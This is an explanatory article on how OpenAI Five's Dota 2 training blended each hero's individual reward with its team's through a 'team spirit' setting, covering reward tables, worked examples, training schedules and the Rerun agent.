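# Team spirit in OpenAI Five: blending individual and team reward in Dota 2 training

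## Dota 2, OpenAI Five and the need to divide reward among five heroes

OpenAI Five was a computer program that played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, developed the program in 2018 and 2019. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five characters, called heroes, on its team. The copies learned by playing the game repeatedly for a numerical reward, so OpenAI had to decide how to divide the reward among the heroes. It controlled this with a number it named team spirit. At 0, each hero received only the reward it had earned itself, while at 1, each received the average of all five heroes' rewards. OpenAI raised the number during training.

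Most of the public record comes from OpenAI. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the training system and the reward, and lists the matches. OpenAI had published the paper on its own site in December 2019. Blog posts from 2018 and 2019 cover the earlier stages.

### The game

Dota 2 takes place on a square map with a base in each of two opposite corners. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's ancient. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Weak soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, constantly march along the lanes and attack any enemy they meet. Defensive towers stand along each lane, and a team normally has to break through them before it can reach the ancient. Each team sees only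 the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

Heroes start weak and grow stronger through experience, which raises their level and improves their abilities, and gold, which buys items. Both come from killing creeps and enemy heroes. The gold for a creep goes to whichever hero lands the killing blow, or "last hit", so two teammates in one lane compete for the same gold. Players can also "deny" the enemy gold by killing a weakened creep on their own side. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explained that gold matters because it reflects how quickly a team can buy upgrades. Killing a rich, important hero earns more gold than killing a poor one.

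A dead hero reappears ("respawns") at its base after a delay, or sooner if the player pays gold for a "buyback". The death gives the enemy gold and experience and leaves the team one hero short in the meantime. But the team can still benefit overall, for instance if the hero held off the enemy long enough for the other four to destroy a tower.

Human teams deliberately divide gold unequally. They number their five positions by priority for gold, according to Sportskeeda's *Understanding the competitive positions and roles in Dota 2*. Position 1 is the carry, which needs a lot of gold early and becomes extremely strong late in the game, and position 5 is a support. Players in low-priority positions give up gold and levels to teammates who need them more, according to The Game's *Get to know the different roles and positions in a Dota 2 team*. Supports can do useful work with very few resources,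 such as placing wards that reveal parts of the map, and a support who plays well often finishes the game with little gold.

### How the program learned

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by high reward become more common. The policy is the part of the program that chooses the actions. In OpenAI Five, it was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The network took in about 16,000 values describing the visible game and returned a probability for each available action. It did this 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game.

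The reward is a number that the training system computes as the game goes on. Winning earned reward, but that signal came only once in 20,000 steps and gave little guidance, so OpenAI also gave rewards and penalties for intermediate events such as gaining gold, dying or destroying a tower. Researchers call this a shaped reward.

The algorithm gives distant rewards less weight than near ones, multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. OpenAI (2018), announcing the system in June of that year, reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. This lengthened the time over which a reward loses half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. Suppose a hero sacrifices itself and its team takes a tower one minute (450 steps) later. At the moment of the death, the reward for the tower has about 41% of its full weight with γ at 0.998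 and about 87% with γ at 0.9997. Berner and colleagues express the discount as a time horizon, H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. They lengthened this horizon from 60 seconds to 840 while training the agent that beat OG.

The network chooses actions and also forecasts the discounted reward still to come. This forecast is called the value function. The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares the reward that followed each action with the forecast. It makes actions more likely if they turned out better than forecast and less likely if they turned out worse, and it limits how much each update can change the policy.

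OpenAI Five trained through self-play. In 80% of games it played against its current version, and in the other 20% it played against past versions, mostly those it still had trouble beating. The past versions were included to prevent what Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse, in which an agent learns the few tricks that beat its latest version and forgets how to deal with anything else. Because the same network was learning on both sides, a change to the reward also changed the enemy team.

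The program studied no human games. Human data entered the system only through the random variation of item lists in training. OpenAI reported that the heroes at first walked aimlessly around the map, but were collecting gold in the lanes after several hours and following basic human strategies after several days. By the match with OG, the program had played for about 45,000 years, according to OpenAI (2019).

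To measure progress, OpenAI had each new version play against a fixed pool of 83 reference agents and computed a rating with TrueSkill, a system that estimates skill from wins and losses. Random play has a rating of 0, a hand-written script that can beat beginners has about 105, and the version that beat the world champions has 254. An agent rated about 8.3 points above another wins roughly 80% of their games. Four identical small-scale training runs differed from one another by about 2 points, so a smaller difference between two experiments means little.

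### One network, five heroes

The agent that beat OG used five copies of a single network, one for each hero. The copies had identical parameters, so an adjustment prompted by one hero's play changed all five. Only their input and memory could differ. Each copy received a signal marking which hero it controlled, and each had its own LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries information from one step to the next. The rest of the input was nearly the same for all five, since teammates in Dota 2 share what they see.

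OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that there was no explicit communication channel between the heroes' networks. In the final design, however, the networks shared some of their processed input. Before the input reached the five memories, a step called the cross-hero pool took a quarter of it from each hero's copy of the network, kept the largest value at each position across the five, and gave the result to every copy. Each hero's inputs included its own previous action, so some trace of what a teammate had just done may have passed this way. The memories stayed separate, and no copy could compose a message to another.

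Hand-written rules, not the network, bought items, chose which abilities to improve and steered the courier, which carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. A hero's purchases are therefore poor evidence of what the network learned about teamwork.

### The agents and their matches

The name OpenAI Five covers more than one agent, and it matters which of them a given observation describes.

| Date | Training run | Event |
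|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | Earlier run | Beats teams of OpenAI employees and of spectators |
| 5 August 2018 | Long run | Beats a team of very strong players, most with professional experience, 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Long run | Loses two of three private games to the professional team Team Secret |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Long run | Loses to paiN Gaming and to a team of Chinese star players at The International, the game's annual championship |
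| October 2018 to February 2019 | Long run | Wins all ten private games against Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance |
| 13 April 2019 | Long run | Beats OG 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | Long run | Wins 99.4% of 7,257 games open to the public |
| From 18 May 2019 | Rerun | A second agent trains from scratch in the final environment |

The June 2018 agent and the one that beat OG came from separate training runs. At that time OpenAI usually trained each major revision from scratch. In its August account of the 2–1 win, OpenAI (2018) explained that the winning version was an exception, with parameters that had been in training since 9 June, three days after the snapshot that beat the amateurs. Berner and colleagues date the long run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, but they mention working from a simplified history of the experiment, which may account for the three weeks between the two start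 dates. The June agent predates the long run on either date, and its training used much less computation, 11 petaflop/s-days against about 770 for the agent that met OG. Descriptions of OpenAI Five's training settings or selfless style from June 2018, whether by OpenAI or by commentators, are therefore evidence about a different agent from the one that beat OG.

That agent also played a simplified version of the game. It could play only five of the 113 heroes, as The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) pointed out, and both teams used the same five. Until shortly before The International, each hero also had its own invulnerable courier. The extra couriers kept bringing healing items, and OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) traces the program's signature style of constant attack to them.

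By April 2019 most of the restrictions were gone, but the agent that beat OG still played only 17 of the 117 heroes, and neither side could use items that let a player control several units at once. The match took place at a live event in San Francisco, TechCentral reported. OpenAI attributed the turnaround since August to eight times as much training computation. In the public games that followed the match, OpenAI counted a game as a win if the humans abandoned it. Excluding these 3,140 games lowers the win rate only to about 99.0%.

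Rerun is the easier of the two 2019 agents to draw conclusions from, because nobody changed the game or the network while it trained. Berner and colleagues say in one place that its training ended on 12 June and in another that it ended on 12 July. July is almost certainly right, because they also say the training took two months. By the end, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

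### Paying five heroes

When a support and a carry share a lane and an enemy creep is about to die, the team does better if the carry gets the gold. But if each hero's reward depended only on its own gains, the support would get more reward by taking the last hit itself, so training would push it to do that. Training would also discourage healing a teammate or dying to cover a retreat, because the helper would bear the loss while the benefit went into a teammate's reward. Some cooperation would survive, because two heroes who attack together may both gain from the kill, but training would not reinforce help that benefits only the recipient.

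Giving every hero the team's average reward removes that conflict. The support loses nothing by leaving gold to the carry, because the carry's gold raises the support's reward as much as its own would. But each hero is now also rewarded for things it had no part in. If the carry wins a fight while the support is wandering through an empty corner of the map, the support's reward jumps, and the algorithm makes wandering a little more likely. These coincidences cancel out eventually, since teammates win fights about as often when the support is doing something else, but that takes a great many games. Each hero acts 7.5 times a second, so the team makes 375 choices in the ten seconds before a tower falls, and a shared reward doesn't distinguish the choices that brought the tower down from those that had nothing to do with it.

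The credit assignment problem is to work out which action caused a reward. Any program that learns a long game has to solve it across time, and Berner and colleagues write that having five heroes adds a further dimension, because credit must also be assigned across teammates. Dividing credit among teammates matters most at the start of training, when the heroes can barely fight and each needs to find out whether its own attack worked. Purely individual reward becomes a bigger problem later, once the heroes have skills worth combining. Team spirit let OpenAI shift gradually from individual towards shared reward, since a Dota team wins or loses as a whole and Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted actions that served the entire team.

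## How each hero's reward was calculated

The training system calculated a reward for each of the ten heroes at every step of a game. It scored what had just happened, reduced the score according to how long the game had run, subtracted the enemy team's average, and blended each hero's reward with its teammates'. Team spirit was used only in the blending step, but its effect depended on the scoring because some events rewarded one hero and others rewarded all five.

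### Scores for events

OpenAI's team chose the events and their weights at the start of the project, based on its knowledge of Dota 2. Berner and colleagues report only minor changes later, when new versions of the game came out. In the final version, a solo reward went only to the hero concerned, while a team-wide reward went in full to each of the five heroes.

| Event | Reward | Credited |
|---|---|---|
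| Winning the game | 5 | Team-wide |
| Damaging the enemy ancient | 5 × fraction of its health | Team-wide |
| Destroying a tier-one tower | 2.25 | Team-wide |
| Destroying a tier-two tower | 3 | Team-wide |
| Destroying a tier-three tower | 4.5 | Team-wide |
| Destroying a tier-four tower | 2.25 | Team-wide |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team-wide |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team-wide |
| Unlocking mega creeps | 4 | Team-wide |
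| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Team-wide |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Team-wide |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | Solo |
| Spending gold on items without the courier | 0.0006 per unit | Solo |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | Solo |
| Gaining or losing health | 2 × change in health score | Solo |
| Gaining or losing mana | 0.75 × fraction of maximum | Solo |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
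| Last hit on a creep | −0.16 | Solo |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | Solo |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | Solo |

Tier-one towers are furthest from the base, and tier-four towers are beside the ancient. Destroying a barracks makes the attackers' creeps stronger, and destroying all of them unlocks the strongest kind, mega creeps. The Aegis is an item that revives its holder once. Teams get it by killing Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Mana is the energy heroes spend on abilities. The lane penalty applied only during training, when OpenAI randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes to make the games more varied.

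Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of −0.6. The kill also brings gold and experience, which earn their own reward, and Berner and colleagues thought the total was too high without the penalty. A kill still earns a good reward overall. Assists have no separate reward, although OpenAI named them in June 2018 among the statistics behind the reward. A hero that helps with a kill is rewarded through its share of the gold and experience. The independent program luafun, which reuses OpenAI's final weights, handles assists the same way.

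A change in health affects a hero's reward more when the hero has little health left. If *x* is the fraction of health remaining, the health score is (*x* + 1 − (1 − *x*)⁴) / 2, which runs from 0 for a dead hero to 1 for one at full health. The reward changes by twice the change in this score, so a hero loses 0.56 when it drops from full health to half, and another 1.44 when it drops from half to zero. Dying subtracts 1 more. Healing restores the lost health reward.

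The attacking team received two-thirds of the reward for a building in proportion to the damage done and the last third when the building fell. For a tier-one tower, each hero on the team received 1.5 during the attack and 0.75 at the end.

Earning these rewards is not the same as winning. Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward always equals the change in a score assigned to the current situation. Under that method, a program that returns to where it started gains no extra reward overall, so the extra reward cannot make a worse strategy look better than the best one. OpenAI Five's reward lacks this guarantee because, for example, a hero earns reward for receiving gold but loses none when it spends or loses that gold.

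An accident during debugging revealed a small gap between reward and winning. A team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered version won about 55% of its games against the original while earning about the same shaped reward. In a separate small-scale experiment, OpenAI removed every reward except the one for winning or losing. The agent still reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the hand-written script, but it needed far more play to get there. The intermediate rewards therefore made learning faster, but they also rewarded some things that didn't help to win.

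### How the weights differed in 2018

The 2018 reward was nearly the same as the final version. Experience, gold, health, mana, deaths and hero kills had the same weights. The building rewards used different formulas but came to the same totals. For example, a standing tier-one tower had a score of 0.75 × (1 + 2 × its fraction of health), so destroying an undamaged one changed the score by 2.25. Destroying the ancient and winning brought a total of 10 in both versions.

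There was no reward yet for the Aegis or for spending gold, and no penalty for losing the courier. The lane penalty was 0.02, not the later 0.15. The reward for a deny was 0.2 and later fell to 0.15, possibly because of a change to the game. OpenAI moved its training to version 7.20 of the game in December 2018. In that version, a player who denied a creep received 20% of its gold, according to Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update*. For a melee creep, the common kind that fights at close range, that was 7 or 8 gold, worth about 0.045 in reward. Adding that to 0.15 gives nearly the old 0.2.

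The change in the last-hit weight is harder to explain. In 2018 it was +0.16, a bonus on top of the gold and experience. In the final table it is −0.16, which Berner and colleagues describe as a way to reduce the total reward for a last hit to about 0.4. But that total fits a bonus better than a deduction. If 7 or 8 gold was 20% of a melee creep's gold, the creep gave about 35 to 40 gold, worth 0.21 to 0.24 of reward. A bonus of 0.16 brings that to between 0.37 and 0.40. A deduction of 0.16 leaves only 0.05 to 0.08, so the creep would have to give at least 160 experience to bring the total up to 0.4. That is most of the 230 experience a hero needs to reach level 2, according to the experience table in luafun.

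OpenAI may have reversed the weight deliberately, or one of its two lists may contain an error. The −0.16 in luafun isn't independent evidence, since its weights come from OpenAI's table. The difference is large compared with the gold from a single creep, so it affects how strongly a support with low team spirit would compete with its carry for last hits.

### Scaling by game time

Heroes become so much stronger during a game that late fights and late farming produce far more gold, experience and kills than early ones. Without a correction, Berner and colleagues write, the learning algorithm would concentrate on the end of the game and neglect the beginning. They therefore multiplied each reward by

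0.6^(*T* / 10 minutes),

where *T* is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and about 0.10 after 45. A gain of 300 gold earns 1.8 at the start of the game and about 0.18 at the 45-minute mark.

In the final version, the time factor did not apply to the reward for winning or losing, so a win gave a reward of 5 at any point in the game. In 2018 the factor applied to every reward, so an agent that destroyed an undamaged ancient and won at 45 minutes would have received about 1.0 in total, compared with 3.6 at 20 minutes. Under the final rule, the same late win gave about 5.5. The exemption made winning much more important relative to late gold and kills, and it removed a reason to win quickly.

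The factor is the same for all ten heroes at any moment, so it does not change how a reward is divided among teammates or the value of a tower relative to gold that a hero could collect at the same time.

### Subtracting the enemy's average and blending

Hero *i*'s raw reward, ρᵢ, already includes the scaling for game time. The average raw reward is ρ̄ for its team and *E* for the enemy team. The zero-sum step subtracts the enemy average, so hero *i*'s reward becomes ρᵢ − *E*.

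OpenAI explained in June 2018 that the subtraction was meant to stop the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". Suppose all ten heroes leave each other alone and each collects 100 gold, for a raw reward of 0.6. Since the same network plays both sides, it could learn to prolong such a truce and collect reward on both teams without trying to win. After the subtraction, each hero receives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

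The subtraction also penalizes heroes for failing to defend, without a separate rule. Destroying a tier-one tower adds 2.25 to each attacker's reward and subtracts the same amount from each defender's. For winning the game, the amount is 5.

As a result, the average reward in self-play is always zero, however good the program becomes. The *RLGym PPO Guide*, a manual for training bots to play the car-football game Rocket League, warns that a graph of average reward is "basically useless" under such a scheme. Developers have to measure progress another way, as OpenAI did with TrueSkill.

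The blend is the step that contains team spirit, written τ:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Including the subtraction, the final reward is

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄ − *E*.

It makes no difference whether the system subtracts or blends first. If it subtracts first, each hero on the team has *E* taken from its reward, so the team average also falls by *E*. Blending then gives

(1 − τ)(ρᵢ − *E*) + τ(ρ̄ − *E*).

A hero's reward is the same whether the system subtracts the enemy team's average reward, *E*, before or after blending. If it subtracts first, the hero loses (1 − τ)*E* through the individual term and τ*E* through the team term, which add up to *E*. If it blends first, the hero still loses *E*, because blending redistributes reward within a team without changing its average.

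Developers of Rocket League programs later adopted the scheme. The sample code in the *RLGym PPO Guide* uses the same combined formula but also lets the developer adjust the size of the enemy term. *Lucy-SKG* (2023), which presents another Rocket League program, defines a team spirit factor alongside the average rewards of the two teams.

### How much each hero counts

Berner and colleagues' formulas determine how much each of the ten raw rewards contributes to one hero's final reward, though they don't write out these weights. The team average contains one-fifth of each team member's raw reward, including the hero's own. The hero's own raw reward therefore has a weight of (1 − τ) + τ/5, or 1 − 0.8τ. Each teammate's has a weight of τ/5, and each enemy's has a weight of −1/5.

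| Team spirit (τ) | Own raw reward | Each teammate's | Four teammates together | Each enemy's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.64 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.2 |

At a team spirit (τ) of 0.5, a hero's own raw reward still has more weight than those of its four teammates together, because it also counts for one-fifth of the team average. The two weights are equal at τ = 0.625. Even at τ = 0.8, a hero gets 2.25 times as much from a unit of its own raw reward as from a unit of any one teammate's. All five heroes' raw rewards count equally only at τ = 1.

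The weights within the team always add up to 1, so raising team spirit moves weight from the hero to its teammates without creating any. The team's total doesn't change either. Adding up the five final rewards gives

5(1 − τ)ρ̄ + 5τρ̄ − 5*E* = 5(ρ̄ − *E*),

and τ has dropped out. Team spirit also has no effect on the weight of the enemies' rewards, which stays at −0.2 throughout.

### One kill at different settings

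Suppose a hero kills an enemy without help at the start of the time scale and gains 300 gold and 300 experience. Its raw reward is 300 × 0.006 + 300 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 1.8. The victim's raw reward is −1 for dying. Ignoring changes in health, and if nothing else happens, the killer's team averages 1.8 / 5 = 0.36 and the victim's team averages −0.2.

At τ = 0, the killer receives 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0. Its four teammates earned nothing themselves, but each still receives 0.2 because the enemy team's average reward fell by that amount. At τ = 1, the team shares the 1.8 equally, so each of the five heroes receives 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.56.

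| Hero | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.56 |
| Each teammate of the killer | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Killer's team in total | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Victim | −1.36 | −0.96 | −0.56 |
| Each teammate of the victim | −0.36 | −0.46 | −0.56 |
| Victim's team in total | −2.80 | −2.80 | −2.80 |

As team spirit rises, the killer receives less reward, and its teammates together receive that much more. The victim's teammates take on part of the penalty for its death.

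If two heroes make the kill together and share the gold and experience equally, the one that lands the final blow has a raw reward of 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.6. The helper has 1.2, because the deduction for a kill applies only to the killer. At τ = 0, the killer's final reward is 0.8 and the helper's is 1.4. At τ = 1, all five heroes receive 0.56, as before, including the three who took no part.

In a real game, the experience and gold for a kill vary. Esports Tales gives the experience in version 7.20 as 40 plus 14% of the victim's experience, divided by the number of killers. A lone killer would get 300 from a victim with about 1,860 experience, which is a level-5 hero in luafun's table. Gold depends on the victim's level and wealth and on how many heroes took part, according to the patch notes in *Product Update* (2018) from Valve, the company that makes Dota 2. Valve also gave a team that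 was behind an extra 70 gold plus 2.6% of the victim's wealth, divided among the killers. For a victim worth 5,000 gold, the killers would share an extra 200.

If the victim had started the fight at full health, it would have lost another 2 of raw reward as its health fell to zero. This would have given each hero on the killer's team another 0.4, whatever the value of τ.

### A tower against a hero's own gold

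Raising team spirit spreads more of the reward for a kill across the team. It also changes which events count most toward each hero's reward, because blending reduces the rewards a hero earns alone but leaves team-wide rewards at full size.

When a tier-one tower falls, all five heroes have the same raw reward of 2.25. The team average is also 2.25, so any blend of the two is 2.25. By contrast, a hero's own gold counts with a weight of only 1 − 0.8τ. The amount of its own gold that would earn a hero as much reward as the tower is

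2.25 / (0.006 × (1 − 0.8τ)) = 375 / (1 − 0.8τ).

To match the 2.25 reward it gets when its team takes the tower, a hero would have to collect 375 gold for itself at τ = 0, 625 at 0.5, about 1,040 at 0.8 and 1,875 at 1. At τ = 0, a hero that could either help take the tower or collect 400 gold for itself would get more immediate reward from the gold (2.4 against 2.25). At τ = 1, the same gold would bring it only 0.48.

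Berner and colleagues mention the reason in passing, noting that at a team spirit of 1, team-wide rewards are five times as large in total as solo rewards with the same listed value. The team's totals are the same at every setting: the tower adds 11.25 to the five heroes' combined reward, and 400 gold for one hero adds 2.4. At τ = 0, however, a hero's own reward doesn't include what its four teammates receive for the tower. Raising τ brings the hero's choice into line with the team's total.

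Team spirit doesn't change the relative sizes of a hero's own solo rewards. The penalty for its death always cancels the reward for about 167 of its own gold, because the blend shrinks both by the same factor.

The tower figures cover only the reward for the building itself. According to the Dota 2 Wiki's *Effigy buildings*, destroying some buildings also gives gold to the team or to the player who lands the last hit. Gold buys items that help later, and a trained agent would include some of that benefit in its forecast of future reward.

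Berner and colleagues divided the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, so the ratios between rewards matter more than their absolute size. As team spirit (τ) rises and solo rewards shrink, towers, barracks and victory therefore gain importance relative to a hero's own gold and kills. Two agents trained at different values of τ differ both in how much they share rewards and in how much they stand to gain from attacking buildings. If the agent with higher team spirit groups up more often to take towers, the larger relative reward for towers could account for part of the difference.

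## The values team spirit took during training

Between June 2018 and December 2019, OpenAI gave four different ranges for team spirit. The value starts low and ends high in all of them, but the end points differ, mostly because the figures describe different training runs.

| Training run | Start | End | Own reward relative to one teammate's, at the start | The same, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
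| June 2018 agent, as announced | 0 | 1 | Teammate's counts for nothing | Equal |
| 2018 experiment, more exact figures | 0.2 | 0.97 | 21 times | 1.15 times |
| Long run | 0.3 | 1.0 | 12.7 times | Equal |
| Rerun | 0.3 | 0.8 | 12.7 times | 2.25 times |

The last two columns compare how much a hero received for each unit of its own raw reward with how much it received for each unit of one teammate's. The ratio of the first amount to the second is (5 − 4τ)/τ.

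OpenAI wrote in its June 2018 announcement that it raised team spirit "from 0 to 1 over training". The range of 0.2 to 0.97 also dates from 2018 and probably describes the same agent or a closely related one, so the announcement may have rounded the figures. Rounding 0.2 down to 0 matters more than rounding 0.97 up to 1, because at 0 a hero gets no reward when a teammate gains gold or experience. The two later runs both started at 0.3, which Berner and colleagues also used as the default in their small-scale experiments.

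### Raising the value by hand

Team spirit is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose rather than one the network learns. No formula tied its value to the agent's skill. During the long run, OpenAI's team waited until improvement levelled off and then changed one or more settings. The team lacked the computing power to test each change in a separate run, so it tested changes in the main run, kept those that worked and reversed others. Berner and colleagues do not claim that the resulting values were the best available.

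In the last days before OpenAI Five's defeats at The International in August 2018, the team kept changing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, in the hope of a surprise improvement. The team later openly criticized this hand tuning and called such frantic search "designing skyscrapers".

Once the team had picked a new value for a setting such as team spirit, the system usually moved to it in a straight line over one to three days. Team spirit therefore didn't have to creep upward throughout training. In Rerun, it stayed at 0.3 for 13 days, rose to 0.8 over the next day or two and remained there for nearly six weeks. OpenAI had planned Rerun's sequence of changes in advance, using what it had learned from the long run. Berner and colleagues give the point at which each change began:

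| Day | Iteration | TrueSkill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15,000 | 210 | Team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 20 | 23,000 | 232 | Time horizon from 180 to 360 seconds |
| 33 | 43,000 | 245 | Entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001 |
| 42 | 54,000 | 258 | Learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.000005 |

An iteration is 32 updates of the network. The entropy coefficient sets the size of a bonus for varying the agent's actions, so lowering it lets the agent choose its highest-rated actions more often.

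At a rating of 210, Rerun was far better than the hand-written script, though still 44 points below the agent that beat OG. Its heroes had become competent players while learning mostly from their own rewards. Raising team spirit to 0.8 changed those rewards. For the lone kill worked through earlier, the killer's final reward fell from 1.57 to 0.85, and each teammate's rose from 0.31 to 0.49. The gold a hero had to earn to match the reward for a tier-one tower rose from about 490 to about 1,040. If OpenAI had made the switch all at once, the value function's forecasts would have been wrong for every solo reward.

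Rerun gained 22 rating points in the week after the change began. It's hard to say how much of that came from team spirit, because OpenAI didn't keep training a copy at 0.3 for comparison, and the agent was still improving anyway.

### Rerun's result at 0.8

Rerun never trained at a team spirit above 0.8, yet it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI had planned to raise team spirit to 1, with a horizon of 840 seconds and a learning rate of 0.000001. Rerun was a check on whether the final code and settings could reproduce OpenAI Five's skill, and OpenAI stopped the run once it reached that level, before these changes were due.

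This doesn't show that 0.8 is a better setting than 1, because the two runs differed in many other ways.

| | Long run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Final team spirit | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Final time horizon | 840 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Final learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Steps of play in each batch | 0.98 to 3.1 million | 0.98 million |
| Average uses of each piece of training data | 0.8 to 2.7 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
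| Size of the LSTM memory | 2,048 units, later 4,096 | 4,096 units |
| Game and inputs | Changed repeatedly | Final version throughout |

Changes made during the long training run may have limited the agent's skill. More than twenty times, OpenAI transferred the learned parameters to an altered network or game and continued training, a process it called surgery. OpenAI said the parameters had already been through six major revisions by August 2018. After The International, the team spent several weeks training with as many as 25 heroes, but OpenAI said in April 2019 that the agent's play with the new heroes hadn't improved fast enough to reach professional level in time. The agent also switched to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before it met OG. Berner and colleagues note that the agent from the long run levelled off at a lower skill than the one trained from scratch, and they regard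 this as an unsolved problem with long-running training.

Reusing data may have contributed too. In small-scale experiments, using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and the long run sometimes averaged that many uses.

The timing of Rerun's gains also makes it hard to credit them to team spirit. On day 42, after four weeks with team spirit at 0.8, Rerun was rated only 4 points above the agent that beat OG, which was rated 254. A 4-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 66%, and a 98% win rate takes a lead of about 20 points. Ratings from a pool of opponents don't exactly predict results between two particular agents, but much of Rerun's advantage seems to have appeared in the last two weeks, which began with the tenfold cut in the learning rate.

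A fair comparison of team spirit at 0.8 and 1 would have continued training two copies of the same agent, changing only that value. Berner and colleagues ran such a test for the time horizon. They continued training copies of an agent trained at 180 seconds, using horizons from 45 to 720 seconds, and the copies with longer horizons won more games. They report no equivalent test for team spirit, although they expected 1 to work best late in training.

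Rerun surpassed the agent that beat the world champions, even though each hero still got 2.25 times as much reward from its own gold as from a teammate's. Fully shared reward therefore wasn't necessary for play at that level, though it might have made Rerun even stronger.

### Divine Rapier

Rerun also had a problem that OpenAI had not seen in OpenAI Five's longer training run. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and any ally or enemy can then pick it up. OpenAI first trained Rerun with all the final items available from the start. As the heroes began to use Rapiers, their reward per game and TrueSkill rating fell, which Berner and colleagues describe as a negative feedback loop. When they repeated the experiment without Rapiers for sale, the rating kept rising. The 98% result may come from a run with this ban, in which case the two agents also differed in what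 they could buy.

Berner and colleagues suspect that the Rapier made rewards too erratic. The item gives its holder a large advantage and can change hands in a moment, so the value function may have been unable to learn to predict future reward reliably. The long training run included the Rapier only after team spirit had reached 1, and they think this is why it avoided the problem.

The blending formula makes their guess plausible, at least in part. Suppose the holder earns an extra 5 of raw reward with the Rapier and then dies, and whoever picks it up earns the next 5. The original holder's final reward from each 5 depends on who has the item:

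| Who has the Rapier | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original holder | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| A teammate | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| An enemy | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

With team spirit at 1, a hero's reward is the same whichever member of its team has the Rapier. A hero that loses the Rapier to the enemy still loses reward, but only 2.0, compared with 4.8 when team spirit is 0.3.

OpenAI didn't test the idea by changing team spirit alone, and other explanations are possible. The long run had been training for five months when the Rapier was added, so its heroes were already skilled. OpenAI also tried, where it could, to phase in new features by using them in a few training games at first and then gradually in more. Rerun's heroes had to learn about the Rapier along with everything else.

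OpenAI published only the first and last values of team spirit for the long run, but this episode helps to show when it changed. Berner and colleagues list the Rapier among the changes of 28 November 2018, so team spirit must have reached 1 by then. The agents that beat SG Esports in January 2019, Alliance in February and OG in April had therefore all trained with fully shared reward, the OG agent for at least four and a half months. Team spirit could have been lower at the time of earlier matches, including the defeats at The International.

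### Different values in different games

When OpenAI first introduced team spirit, it also tried varying the value between training games, picking one of four at random for each game. The network received the value as an input, so it could adapt its play and its forecasts to that game's reward. OpenAI hoped the agent would explore different styles, with some very selfless games and some very selfish ones.

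After a short period, the team decided that the variation wasn't helping and turned it off. If OpenAI had continued, it might have trained a single network that played more or less selfishly depending on an input. Comparing that network's games at the four settings would have shown how team spirit affected behaviour far more directly than comparing separate training runs.

Each of the four values in the experiment had its own table entry of 128 learned numbers, which the network received as input along with general information about the game. OpenAI could add parameters through surgery but couldn't easily remove them, so it left one entry permanently connected after the experiment.

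In principle, this did no harm. The next layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, *W*, and adds a set of constants, *B*. If the real inputs are *g* and the leftover numbers are *E*, then

*W*[*g*, *E*] + *B* = *W*[*g*, 0] + *B*′, where *B*′ = *W*[0, *E*] + *B*.

*E* no longer varied, so it had the same effect as a different set of constants, and the network could represent exactly the same behaviour with or without it.

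These were the 128 numbers that Berner and colleagues set to zero while debugging a failed surgery, which gave the agent its 55% win rate against the original. The network's behaviour changed because the replacement left *B* as it was. The agent had already been trained, and the change affected a leftover input rather than how its reward had been shared, so this didn't test a team spirit of 0. Berner and colleagues also tried moving the 128 numbers in random directions, which always made the agent worse. They couldn't explain why zero was special.

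They say training had missed the improvement because it left the shaped reward about the same. Each hero gets 10 more reward for a win than for a loss, so raising the win rate from 50% to 55% adds only 0.5 to its average reward per game, about the reward for gaining 83 gold at the start of a game. A gain that small could easily disappear among the other rewards, or slightly worse farming could cancel it.

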